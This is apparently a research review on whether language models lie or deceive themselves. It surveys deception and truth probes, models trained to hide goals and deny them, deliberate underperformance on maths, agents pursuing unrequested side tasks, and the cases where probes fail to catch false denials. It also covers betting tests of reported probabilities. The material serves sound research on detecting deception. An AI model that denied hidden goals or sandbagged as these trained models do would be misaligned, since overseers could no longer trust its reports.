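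A truth probe scores a statement regardless of who made it, so to catch a lie, researchers have to compare the score with what the model said. A deception probe is meant to detect the lie directly by scoring the model's answer, and researchers train it on examples of a model being honest and being deceptive. In one design that Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested in *Did you lie?*, the model processes factual statements after an instruction to be honest or to deceive, and the probe learns to tell the two conditions apart. In another, the researchers ask the model whether it lied and read the activations at its "yes" or "no".

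A deception probe can learn to detect something other than lying. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) inserted replies that gave no answer, true or false, and probes could still distinguish models instructed to be honest from models instructed to deceive. Since the replies contained no lies, the probes were detecting the instruction.

### Detecting knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoided the question of whether a model intends to deceive anyone. They tried to detect *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. Such a statement could even turn out to be true, if the model was wrong about it. They count a model as believing something if at least one of these conditions holds:

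- The text in front of the model contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a search the model has just run.
- The model reliably says it once researchers remove a pressure or incentive to say the opposite.
- The model did well in training that required it to learn that the statement was true.

Almost all their training examples rely on evidence in the text. In a typical one, a model gives a wrong answer, the user asks whether it answered accurately, and it replies "Yes". Such falsehoods are easy to collect because anyone can spot them by reading the conversation. The researchers assembled 163,016 conversations, half of them containing a knowing falsehood, and trained several kinds of probe on them. Some probes were more complex than a linear classifier and combined activations from many tokens and layers.

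The researchers first tested the probes on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some agents had instructions to pursue a second task the user had not asked for. After each step, the researchers asked the agent whether it had done anything the user did not request, inserted both "yes" and "no" as its reply, and compared the probe's scores for the two. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. The best monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976.

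Other tests used falsehoods that a reader could not identify from the conversation. In one, the researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They gave it a hint pointing to a different answer, then asked whether it would have answered the same way without the hint. The best probes were nearly perfect on all but the smallest models. But comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to admitting and denying the hint's influence worked about as well on most of these models.

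Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. For five of these, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two models that secretly assumed the user was female or male, and only 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at maths when the question was in English. They suspect that this last model often did not believe it did this. When the conversation included an example of the model deliberately getting a sum wrong, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

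One of the eight models recommended a fictional company called Bird Labs to business customers but behaved normally with customers on a free plan. It denied to both groups that it had a hidden goal. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest answers, the probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of the denials to free-plan customers, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free-plan customers might, in a sense, believe that it has no hidden goal.

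If so, the denial was sincere and there was no mismatch to detect. A behavioural test would have been more useful. An investigator could have posed as a business customer, asked where to rent computing power, and seen whether the model recommended Bird Labs.

The lies used to test the hidden-goal models were also selected in a way that favours the probe. The researchers kept only lies that another AI system could recognise from the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. They removed this reasoning before applying the probe, but the selection would still have excluded most sincere false denials. They acknowledge that a probe can only be as accurate as the model's own belief.

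### Knowing which statements are lies

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies and honest statements. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that researchers must already know what the model believes to identify such examples. An experimenter can show a person a playing card, ask her to lie about it, and be confident that she still knows which card it is. But a prompt meant to make a model lie may change what it believes, or lead it to treat the conversation as fiction.

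Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. Gemini then said it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Smith and colleagues concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its answer was a sincere mistake.

In another test, a prompt told Gemini that it was a secret service agent guarding a secure facility, and the president asked whether there had been a breach. Gemini's answer included stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. Models given prompts like this almost always dropped the character when told they could stop role-playing. Like an actor, Gemini probably did not believe there was a real president to deceive.

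If researchers label sincere mistakes as lies, they will underrate a good detector. Suppose they label 100 statements as lies, but the model believes 30 of them. A perfect mismatch detector would flag only the other 70, and the researchers would conclude that it had missed almost a third of the lies. A detector that had merely learned to recognise false statements would flag all 100 and appear better.

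In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked Chinese models about politically sensitive subjects on which these models often repeat their government's position, and an American model judged which answers were false. On all but the smallest model, the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the judge did not assess what the Chinese models believed. Some of them sometimes answered truthfully, which suggests that they had the information. The probes could still have been responding to the style of an official statement.

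A model trained to lie may not know the truth. If it is trained to say that the sky is green, it might come to believe it, or might say it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

They therefore trained 13 models of their own and looked for signs of the hidden belief in the models' written reasoning. They also tested whether some models used the belief in unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model with the hidden belief that the user was a woman had to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the correct verb form depends on the speaker's sex. It used the feminine form, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. Across such tasks, the gender models acted on the hidden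 belief 60 per cent of the time in one version and 78 per cent in a newer one.

Even with this better evidence of belief, three detectors that relied on activations or answer probabilities performed much worse on these models than on models that were only told to lie. Their median AUROCs were between 0.62 and 0.75, compared with 0.87 to 0.93 on the models told to lie. Mislabelled lies are therefore probably not the only reason detectors fail. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on seven of the same trained models and one of their own. One probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, so better probes and more varied training data seem to help.

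Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their method is circular. To show that a model is lying, they first have to find evidence of what it believes, which is already a kind of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that leave some sign elsewhere, so its results may not apply when there is no other evidence of what the model believes.

Smith and colleagues think that actions could provide better evidence. If a dog wants food and goes to the kitchen, we can infer that it believes there is food there. We are often unsure what a chatbot wants, if anything, and almost all it does is say things. When it contradicts itself, we have no more reason to treat one statement as its real belief than the other. An AI agent that uses tools has more opportunities to act against what it says.

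### Asking an easier question later

Some researchers have tried to reveal a model's belief by asking a simpler follow-up question. Wu and colleagues asked models whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts, then compared the answer with the model's answer to an easier question. If the model got only the easier question right, they took this as a sign that it had known the right answer to the first. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the second question changes the text the model is working from, and therefore its internal state. The later answer shows what the model favours now, which may not be what it believed before.

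Shkolnikov showed how this can go wrong by telling two models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Up to that point, a model's text and internal state were the same in every run, so it could not have chosen option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. Yet when Shkolnikov later asked what it had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten options. When the text specified which option was the model's secret choice, the model gave that option about 99.9 per cent of its answer probability.

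A bet raises the same problem if it makes Dana think harder about her partner. But Shkolnikov's experiment is an extreme case, because there was no earlier choice to recover. If a model reliably names the capital of France, it had that information before anyone asked, though it may not have used it when it gave a false answer. It is less clear that the model had the information in Wu and colleagues' task, because a model could fail to follow a long chain of contacts and still answer an easier question correctly.

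A single false answer may be an unlucky draw rather than a lie or self-deception, because models usually pick each token partly at random, according to the probabilities they assign. Shkolnikov asked models simple questions about an equipment log they could read. In most cases, the sampling settings ruled out the less likely answer. Where they did not, about one answer in five was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

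Shkolnikov also tested for a motive to mislead without asking the model what it had believed earlier. Two models played a stock trader who had used inside information and now had to report to a manager. When the manager did not already know about the tip, Gemma leaned 33 percentage points further towards concealing it, and Qwen 13 points further. This suggests that the prospect of misleading someone affected the answer. But when the question was phrased negatively, the effect shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

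### Errors that a model registers but does not report

In the hidden-goal tests, the model's own answer probabilities were about as informative as the best probes. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a case where a probe did much better than the model's report. They gave five small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. For example, the text might say that twelve boxes at five dollars each cost 61 dollars in total, and the model had to continue from there.

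A linear probe distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. It scored above 0.91 on types of error missing from its training examples, such as a wrong unit or a misplaced decimal point, so it had not just memorised each kind of mistake. But the models almost never expressed doubt. When they had to state their confidence, they almost always chose the highest or lowest rating, and their answers were wrong about equally often with either.

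If a person's brain registered an error while she confidently built on it, we might suspect that she held two contradictory beliefs. But these models had no apparent motive to ignore the mistake, and it is doubtful that they believed there was a mistake. On the view that belief is a readiness to speak and act in certain ways, information that affects neither speech nor action is not a belief.

The signal seems to have had little effect on what the models did. The same probe could not predict which altered problems a model would get wrong because of the planted error, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. When the researchers had the model redo the altered step, the probe flagged errors much less often, but the final answers did not improve correspondingly. However, there may have been too few failures caused by the planted errors to test whether the probe could predict them, since the models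 solved only 23 to 31 per cent of the original problems and the planted errors lowered this by just 4 to 8 points.

### When a probe should miss self-deception

A truth probe exposes a falsehood when a model asserts a statement that the probe scores as false. It should miss self-deception when the model has come to represent the false statement the way it represents true ones. In the two-activation example, if training changed a false statement's activations from −0.5 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5, the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true would rise from 12 per cent to 92, matching the model's assertion. A deception probe should miss the falsehood too, because the model would be in much the same state as when it answers honestly.

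*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compares two copies of GPT-2, a small, old language model. Nyoma trained one to answer questions correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and wrongly if it did. The other learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma then measured how complex the pattern of activations was, on the theory that a model that has learned the correct answer but gives another has more competing information to represent. Average complexity was 0.165 when the first copy gave wrong answers but 0.077 for the second copy, almost the same as the 0.076 for correct answers.

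The trigger word may explain part of the high figure, because longer prompts also raise this measure. But neither of the two low figures involved a trigger, and they suggest that a model trained only on falsehoods can look very much like an honest one. Nyoma assumed, but did not directly check, that the second copy could no longer access the right answers.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play instructions barely shifted a model's internal representation of true and false statements, while one kind of training moved its representations of some false statements more than a quarter of the way towards those of the true ones. The model's own reports can change too. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidently Deceptive* that models usually rated their deceptive answers as unlikely to be true, but some models trained to answer falsely rated their false answers as likely to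 be true.

One reply is that accurate information may survive in the activations even when a probe seems to show that it has gone. Jayabahu tested this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. After training with rewards, one model lied to the rival every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning it ranked true and false almost exactly backwards. Taken alone, that score could suggest that the model had lost track of the truth or reversed it.

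But with allies, the true value and the value the model is supposed to say are always the same, so training on those conversations could not teach the probe to distinguish them. With rivals, the probe tracked the value the model was supposed to say. Jayabahu then trained a second probe on conversations of both kinds, labelled with the true value, and its AUROC was 1.000, so the model's internal state contained the true value with rivals too. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from including rivals.

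This matters for self-deception because most truth probes are trained on ordinary facts, which a model has no reason to misstate. Such a probe could be tracking what the model is inclined to say. If the model then gave a flattering falsehood, the probe would label it true, even if the model still contained accurate information. Finding no mismatch therefore does not prove that the model has a single distorted belief. Jayabahu's remedy requires labelled examples of the model saying false things, which researchers may not have if they don't yet know which of its statements are false.

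Finding leftover information does not prove a dual belief either, because the prompt stated the secret value and the second probe might only have been reading a stored copy. When a model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, a probe could still recover it, but only from deeper layers. This suggests that probes can sometimes read values a model has worked out, as well as values copied from the prompt.

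The model may also not use what a probe recovers. Jayabahu tried to make the reward-trained model tell the truth by pushing its activations in the direction the second probe had found, but at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. In another model, a stronger push made more than half the tested answers truthful. But Jayabahu applied the same push every time, which may just have biased the model towards one answer. Mele had a similar doubt about people's skin responses to recordings of their own voices.

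A probe can find accurate information in a model's activations only if the model took that information in. Suppose an AI agent is researching whether a product is safe, and it stops reading as soon as it finds a reassuring article. Even a perfect probe could not recover the contents of the articles it never opened. An investigator would have to look at which articles the agent chose to read, and compare its searches with those of an agent that had no reason to prefer a reassuring answer.

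## Whether language models act on the probabilities they report

Researchers who cannot see inside a model can ask it for a probability, give it a decision to make, and compare the two, as with Dana's 20 per cent and her choices on the price list. Dana remembers what she told the experimenter and may bet to match it. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model because it normally starts each conversation with no record of the last one. They can ask for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another, so neither answer can influence the other.

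### Decisions that reveal more than the report

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to medical diagnosis. They described a patient to a model and asked how likely the patient was to have a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked the model to say whether the patient had the condition or decline to decide. They knew whether each patient had the condition, either from health data or from a simulation that a pediatrician had designed.

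Yamin and colleagues made no assumption about what a model prefers. A model that diagnoses a disease after reporting a 20 per cent probability of it might be careless, or it might treat a missed disease as much worse than a false alarm. They therefore looked for conditions that any roughly rational decision-maker would meet, whatever its preferences and even if its choices varied somewhat at random.

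The first condition is that once we know the reported probability, the action should tell us nothing more about the truth. If p is the report, a is the action, and θ is 1 when the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise, then

Pr(θ = 1 | p, a) = Pr(θ = 1 | p).

Suppose a model reports a 30 per cent chance of heart disease for each of 200 patients, and 60 of them have it. The reports are right on average. In separate conversations, the model diagnoses heart disease in 100 of these patients and clears the other 100. If the 30 per cent figure reflected all the information the model had extracted from the patients' descriptions, about 30 patients in each group would be ill. But suppose 50 of the patients it diagnosed are ill, and only 10 of those it cleared. The model must have used information about these patients in its diagnoses that its reports left out.

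We can also measure how much information the reports left out. Predicting 30 per cent for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21. Predicting 50 per cent for the patients the model diagnosed and 10 per cent for the others gives 0.17, which is 19 per cent lower.

A model that reported random numbers and diagnosed people at random would also meet the first condition. The second condition is that, as the reported probability of illness rises, the model should shift steadily towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Suppose a model diagnosed heart disease in 20 per cent of the patients to whom it gave a 10 per cent chance of having it, 60 per cent of those to whom it gave a 30 per cent chance, and 40 per cent of those to whom it gave a 60 per cent chance. No view about the relative harm of false alarms and missed diseases would explain why its diagnoses became more common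 and then less common.

Yamin and colleagues prove that such data can test only these two conditions. A model's answers match those of some roughly rational decision-maker who sincerely holds the reported probabilities if and only if the model meets both.

They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 patients for each of four medical conditions, with five repetitions. All 16 pairings of model and task failed the first requirement, because the model's action always gave some information about the truth beyond its reported probability. The table shows the percentage by which prediction errors fell when a statistical program could use the action as well as the reported probability.

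| | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15 | 11 | 5 | 30 |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 pairings. Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. That is fair for three of the tasks, but on heart disease GPT-5 with high reasoning still left out a noticeable amount, and DeepSeek R1 left out more than the model in the invented example.

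The second condition held up better. Choices moved steadily with the reported probability in nine pairings, and the data were compatible with a weaker version of the condition in six more. The only clear violation was by Llama on fever.

A model's diagnoses can contain information that its reported probabilities lack, even if it is hiding nothing, because the reports are unsteady. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the model's probabilities typically varied by about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model's best estimate of the chance of a disease is 40 per cent for one patient and 20 per cent for another, but it happens to report 30 per cent for both. When it assesses them in separate conversations, it will still be more likely to diagnose the disease in the first patient.

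A model could also meet both conditions while misreporting every probability. Suppose it always reports half of what it believes, so that 60 per cent becomes 30, and diagnoses a disease whenever it believes the chance is above 50 per cent. Its belief can be recovered exactly from its report, so its action adds no further information about that belief, and its diagnoses become more common as its reports rise. It looks like an honest but cautious doctor who diagnoses whenever the chance is above 25 per cent. Yamin and colleagues warn that their tests cannot rule out "deliberate misreporting or deception by a sufficiently sophisticated agent", but even this simple halving rule passes, because the tests allow the model any preferences, and a suitable preference can explain a consistent distortion.

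### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Bets at set odds would reveal a model that reports half the probability it believes. For example, a bet that gains two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not is worth taking when the probability of illness is above 33 per cent. A model that believed the probability was 60 per cent would accept the bet, even though it had reported only 30 per cent.

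*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) included bets like this one. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range or in words such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve presented four decision problems in three versions each. One version was a bet that gained r points if the event happened and lost one point if it didn't. If the event has probability p, the bet's expected value is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(r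 + 1). Smolin and Wilder used gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points, which correspond to thresholds of 33, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. They stated the threshold directly in the second version, and in the third they said how many times worse it would be to miss the event than to raise a false alarm.

They then tested whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. They assumed that the reported probability would equal this number, z, on average, and that the chance of a "yes" to each decision would rise with z according to

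logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β logit(z), with β above zero.

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Each decision has its own α and β, which determine the value of z at which the model is equally likely to output yes or no.

To test this, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from the three probability questions alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions stayed accurate for these models even when the method was fitted without data from that domain or that framing of the decision.

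Researchers do not usually need all 16 answers. In the best models, the single numerical probability captured more than 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. This fits the small discrepancies that Yamin and colleagues found in three of their tasks. Once Smolin and Wilder used the belief they had inferred from all the answers, the decisions of highly capable models added very little information about the truth, which supports the idea that some of the apparent hidden knowledge was noise.

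Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was not worded as a bet. This resembles a dislike of gambling, and taking their bets at face value would be misleading. In the strongest models this difference had largely disappeared, and the thresholds they used were close to the ones in the prompts. If GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the comparison, had been reporting half the probability it believed, its thresholds would have been about half the stated values. So the strongest models did not systematically distort their reports in these tasks, unless they distorted their bets in the same way.

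Smolin and Wilder also tried describing each case with two numbers instead of one, but this predicted the models' answers no better. The second number should have helped if the models had dual beliefs, with one number governing what they say and another governing what they do, so the models showed no sign of such beliefs in these tasks.

The consistency could partly come from how the models reach their answers. Every prompt told the model to give its reasoning first. A model could therefore write down that the patient has a 40 per cent chance of kidney disease, note that 40 is more than 33, and accept the bet. The bet would then just repeat the reported probability in another form. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites research by Tak and colleagues that is consistent with this explanation. They found that language models often violated the basic axioms of rational choice, but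 did so much less when they used more tokens for reasoning. A bet that a model reasons out in writing could miss a belief the model never puts into words, as could a price list that a person fills in deliberately.

Reasoning also makes it harder to compare separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Two copies of a model can therefore reach different views of the same patient. If one reports 20 per cent and the other bets as though the probability were 45 per cent, both may be sincere. Asking for the report and the bet after the same reasoning would solve this problem, but the model could then adjust its bet to match its report, as Dana might.

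### Earlier evidence that models bet against their beliefs

The evidence had looked much worse a year earlier. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have at least $100 billion in revenue in 2027. They then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to place a bet.

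A model that assigns an event a 70 per cent probability should bet on it when the market price implies 50 per cent, and against it when the price implies 90. In tests by Pal and colleagues, models chose the side that matched their stated or inferred beliefs at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more than half the time. Under one of the two goals the models were given, most models' bets were further from what their beliefs implied than if they had not bet. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they did not simply misunderstand betting.

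However, Pal and colleagues told the models that the market was fair. A model that reports 40 per cent, sees a market price of 60 and believes this could reasonably conclude that 60 is right. It would then expect no gain from betting on either side, so its choice would mean little. The models usually chose the same side when the researchers changed the goal, which suggests that something consistent guided their bets. This may have been the market price, which the models had not seen when they gave their own probabilities.

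How consistently a model acted on its confidence also depended on the setting. Pal and colleagues tested whether models would give up their answers when told they were wrong. A consistent model would give up its doubtful answers more readily than its confident ones. GPT-4o came fairly close to doing this, although its bets had been among the least consistent.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure. Models gave useful estimates of their confidence but kept answering questions when the penalty for a wrong answer was high. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. The models would have scored much better by following a rule based on their reported confidence.

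Pal and colleagues tested older models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's comparison, which are newer, accepted and declined bets roughly as their probabilities implied, and adjusted properly when the prompt raised the penalty for one kind of error. It is therefore no longer accurate to say that language models in general bet against what they report. But Smolin and Wilder did not repeat the Metaculus experiment, and their bets did not include a market price that might have changed the model's estimate, so part of the improvement could come from a cleaner test.

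### Models that overrate themselves

Models may be less reliable about their own abilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chances of solving programming problems before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve.

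In a second experiment, each model played a contractor who received nine job offers in a row. A job paid a dollar if the model's code worked and cost a dollar if it failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the jobs so that a model could do half of them on average, so accepting every job would earn nothing. Before each job, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined the offer.

Nearly all of a model's choices fitted a simple rule: it accepted jobs when its stated chance of success was above some level and declined the rest. But the stated chances were too high, so many models accepted too many jobs and made little money. Even after several failures, every model still gave itself an average chance of success above 50 per cent.

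The report and the bet agree, and both are wrong in the flattering direction, as they would be if a single distorted belief produced them. Two features of the experiment make this evidence less convincing. The model gave its confidence and then its decision in the same reply, so the decision may have followed the number because it was already written there. Barkan and colleagues also estimated how cautious each model was from its decisions, then judged those same decisions rational.

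By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, which was the right proportion, but its stated confidence had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this gap to risk aversion, but the same gap would appear if the failures had changed the model's actions more than its reports. A model that reports an 80 per cent chance of success but acts as if the chance were 50 per cent would turn down the same offers as an honest model that dislikes risk. Researchers could tell the two apart by including some jobs that paid on the roll of a die with known odds, because a model that dislikes risk would turn down good odds there too.

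Smolin and Wilder asked about patients, players and experiments rather than a model's own abilities, so their results do not show whether newer models still overrate themselves. In Barkan and colleagues' comparison, which included models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stronger models were not reliably better at judging their own abilities. Successive Claude models became less overconfident about single programming problems, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. On longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

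### Probabilities that contradict one another

A model can act on each probability it reports even if those probabilities are inconsistent with each other. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that if someone bets according to inconsistent probabilities, an opponent can choose a set of bets at those odds, called a Dutch book, that guarantees the opponent a profit.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example from a model's forecasts of a share price. In separate conversations, the model put the chance of a small fall at 40.00 per cent, the chance of a small rise at 38.33 per cent, and the chance of one or the other at 81.67 per cent. The first two add up to only 78.33 per cent. An opponent could buy bets from the model that each pay one dollar, one on a small fall and one on a small rise, for 78.33 cents in total, and sell it a one-dollar bet on "one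 or the other" for 81.67 cents. If the price rises or falls slightly, the opponent collects a dollar and pays out a dollar. Otherwise, none of the bets pays out. Either way, the opponent keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents for each dollar at stake across the three bets.

Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest guaranteed profit of this kind for 15 models, using 14 related questions about the next day's return on each of 100 occasions. The profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate.

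Newer models still have this problem. The comparison included Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, but the most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It gave the same answer 95 per cent of the time when Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question, so random variation does not explain most of its inconsistency. But the inconsistency almost disappeared when all 14 questions were in a single prompt, so the model could evidently make its probabilities consistent when it had the related questions together.

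This complicates the use of separate conversations to test a model's consistency. Separating them keeps one answer from influencing another, but it also means the model can't check its earlier answer, which is the easiest way to stay consistent. Two answers may conflict only because the model worked out each one from scratch.

Coherent probabilities are not necessarily honest either. If Dana reports a 20 per cent chance of an even split and an 80 per cent chance of anything else, nobody can make a Dutch book against her, even if the true figure is 60 per cent. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent. They also caution that they measured a property of the models' responses, which may not match any real belief. Coherence is also different from acting on a reported probability, and Yamin and colleagues found that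 the models whose reports best matched their decisions were not necessarily the ones with coherent probabilities.

### What a model has at stake

Price lists and scoring rules work on people because they want the prize, but a language model cannot spend ten dollars. Yamin and colleagues avoided assumptions about a model's preferences partly because they thought it too difficult to give the model a credible incentive in a simulation.

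In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, and three others predicted whether each would get each question right. In one condition, the predictors only said yes or no. In the other, they also bet play money. They started with a million "LLMCoin", staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds, and were told to finish with as many coins as possible.

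The predictors were right 81.5 per cent of the time with the coins and 79.1 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy rose by 12 percentage points over the four rounds with coins, compared with 3 without. But it started lower with coins, at 75 per cent compared with 79, so some of the improvement was catching up. By the last round, accuracy was about five points higher with coins.

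The size of the stake was more revealing. Predictions backed by up to 1,000 coins were right 74 per cent of the time, while those backed by at least 40,000 were right in 168 of 170 cases. Todasco concludes that the coins gave the models a way to show how confident they were, rather than making them smarter. Asking for a percentage might have worked as well, but the experiment does not show whether it would, because the predictors without coins could answer only yes or no.

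The coins probably did not motivate the models the way money motivates people. In each round, a predictor made 150 predictions and could stake no more coins in total than it had. To end with the most coins on average, it should have staked close to the maximum on its ten or so safest predictions in the first round and one coin on each of the rest. Instead, the models mostly spread their coins over many medium-sized bets. In one run, Qwen 3 Max staked the minimum on every prediction in the first round, passing up easy gains. Although people are often cautious with money too, most would stake more than the minimum on at least some of the bets they expected to win.

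A stake in a prompt is better understood as an instruction for turning a probability into an action. Capable models follow such instructions well, so their bets are good evidence of the probability they are working from. But Dana's prize also counters her reasons for telling a flattering story, and imaginary coins may not do the same for a model's tendencies. If training had given a model a strong tendency to describe its own work as excellent, it might keep doing so however many coins were at stake, and its losses would not show that it sincerely believed the description.

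Yamin and colleagues also told models that they would score the reported probabilities with a proper scoring rule. GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's reports changed no more than they usually did when the researchers repeated a question. The score may not have worked as an incentive for these models, or they may already have been reporting what they believed. Llama's reports changed a great deal, but nobody had given it an incentive to report inaccurately before, so it was probably reacting to the new wording.

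Developers can give a model one kind of stake with real effects by rewarding it during training, which alters its weights. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book as a training signal to make models more coherent. Rewards like this could also make a model bet more accurately, but researchers would then be measuring a different model from the one that made the original statement. A prize that makes Dana think harder raises a milder form of the same problem.

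### No reason to deceive

None of these studies deliberately gave a model a motive to distort its beliefs. The models in the medical tasks gained nothing if a patient turned out to be healthy. In the Werewolf games, Smolin and Wilder always used the viewpoint of a player who was not a werewolf and who benefited from identifying one correctly. Pal and colleagues, Barkan and colleagues, and Todasco rewarded accuracy, if they rewarded anything. The studies therefore test whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether it deceives itself. It is encouraging that strong models act on the probabilities they report when they have no motive to do otherwise, but this doesn't show that they would still do so if they had one. Dana, too, might predict the behaviour of strangers quite fairly if she had kept only her half of the money.

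Andrews and Sarkar accidentally came closest to introducing a motive. One version of their prompt said that the person requesting the forecast had invested about 10 per cent of their savings in the company. This made the model's probabilities less coherent, but so did a note that the person had drunk coffee that morning. Andrews and Sarkar also measured contradictions between forecasts, not whether the forecasts became more hopeful. Even if the forecasts had become more hopeful, the model might have been telling the investor what they wanted to hear, which would not require it to believe anything false.

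The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found is the most likely candidate for self-deception here, because the models erred in their own favor. Training could have given them something like a motive, if people gave higher ratings to answers that sounded capable. But models may just be poor at judging how hard a problem is. Researchers could test this by asking models to predict how other models will perform, as Chance and colleagues proposed for people who had cheated on a quiz. If models overrate one another as much as they overrate themselves, a self-flattering motive would not explain the overconfidence. In Todasco's logs, the predictors also seem to have been too optimistic about weaker models at first, particularly on complicated questions.

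A better test would add a motive to the methods that already work. In the Werewolf task, researchers could tell a random half of the copies that their team would receive a bonus if a particular player turned out to be a werewolf. The bonus would not be evidence about the player, just as the role of farmer or baker in Mayraz's experiment was not evidence about the price. All the copies would report a probability and accept or decline the same bets, and every prompt given to the bonus group would mention the bonus. If the bonus raised only the reports, the copies would be reporting probabilities that they did not act on. If it raised the reports and shifted the bets to match, they would look like people with a single distorted belief. If it changed neither, the result would be hard to interpret, because a model that does not try to win coins may not respond to a bonus either.

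## Language models trained or prompted into false beliefs

Offering a model a bonus in a prompt may not affect its beliefs. Some researchers have used stronger methods, such as asking models to play characters with outdated beliefs, training them on thousands of documents that assert a falsehood, or rewarding them for choices that they later had to justify. In the first two cases, the researchers know which claim is false and how the model came to make it, which they rarely know about a person.

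### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues had models play 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers collected 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light, and 120 falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If playing Darwin changes what a model treats as true, it should mainly affect the falsehoods that Darwin probably believed.

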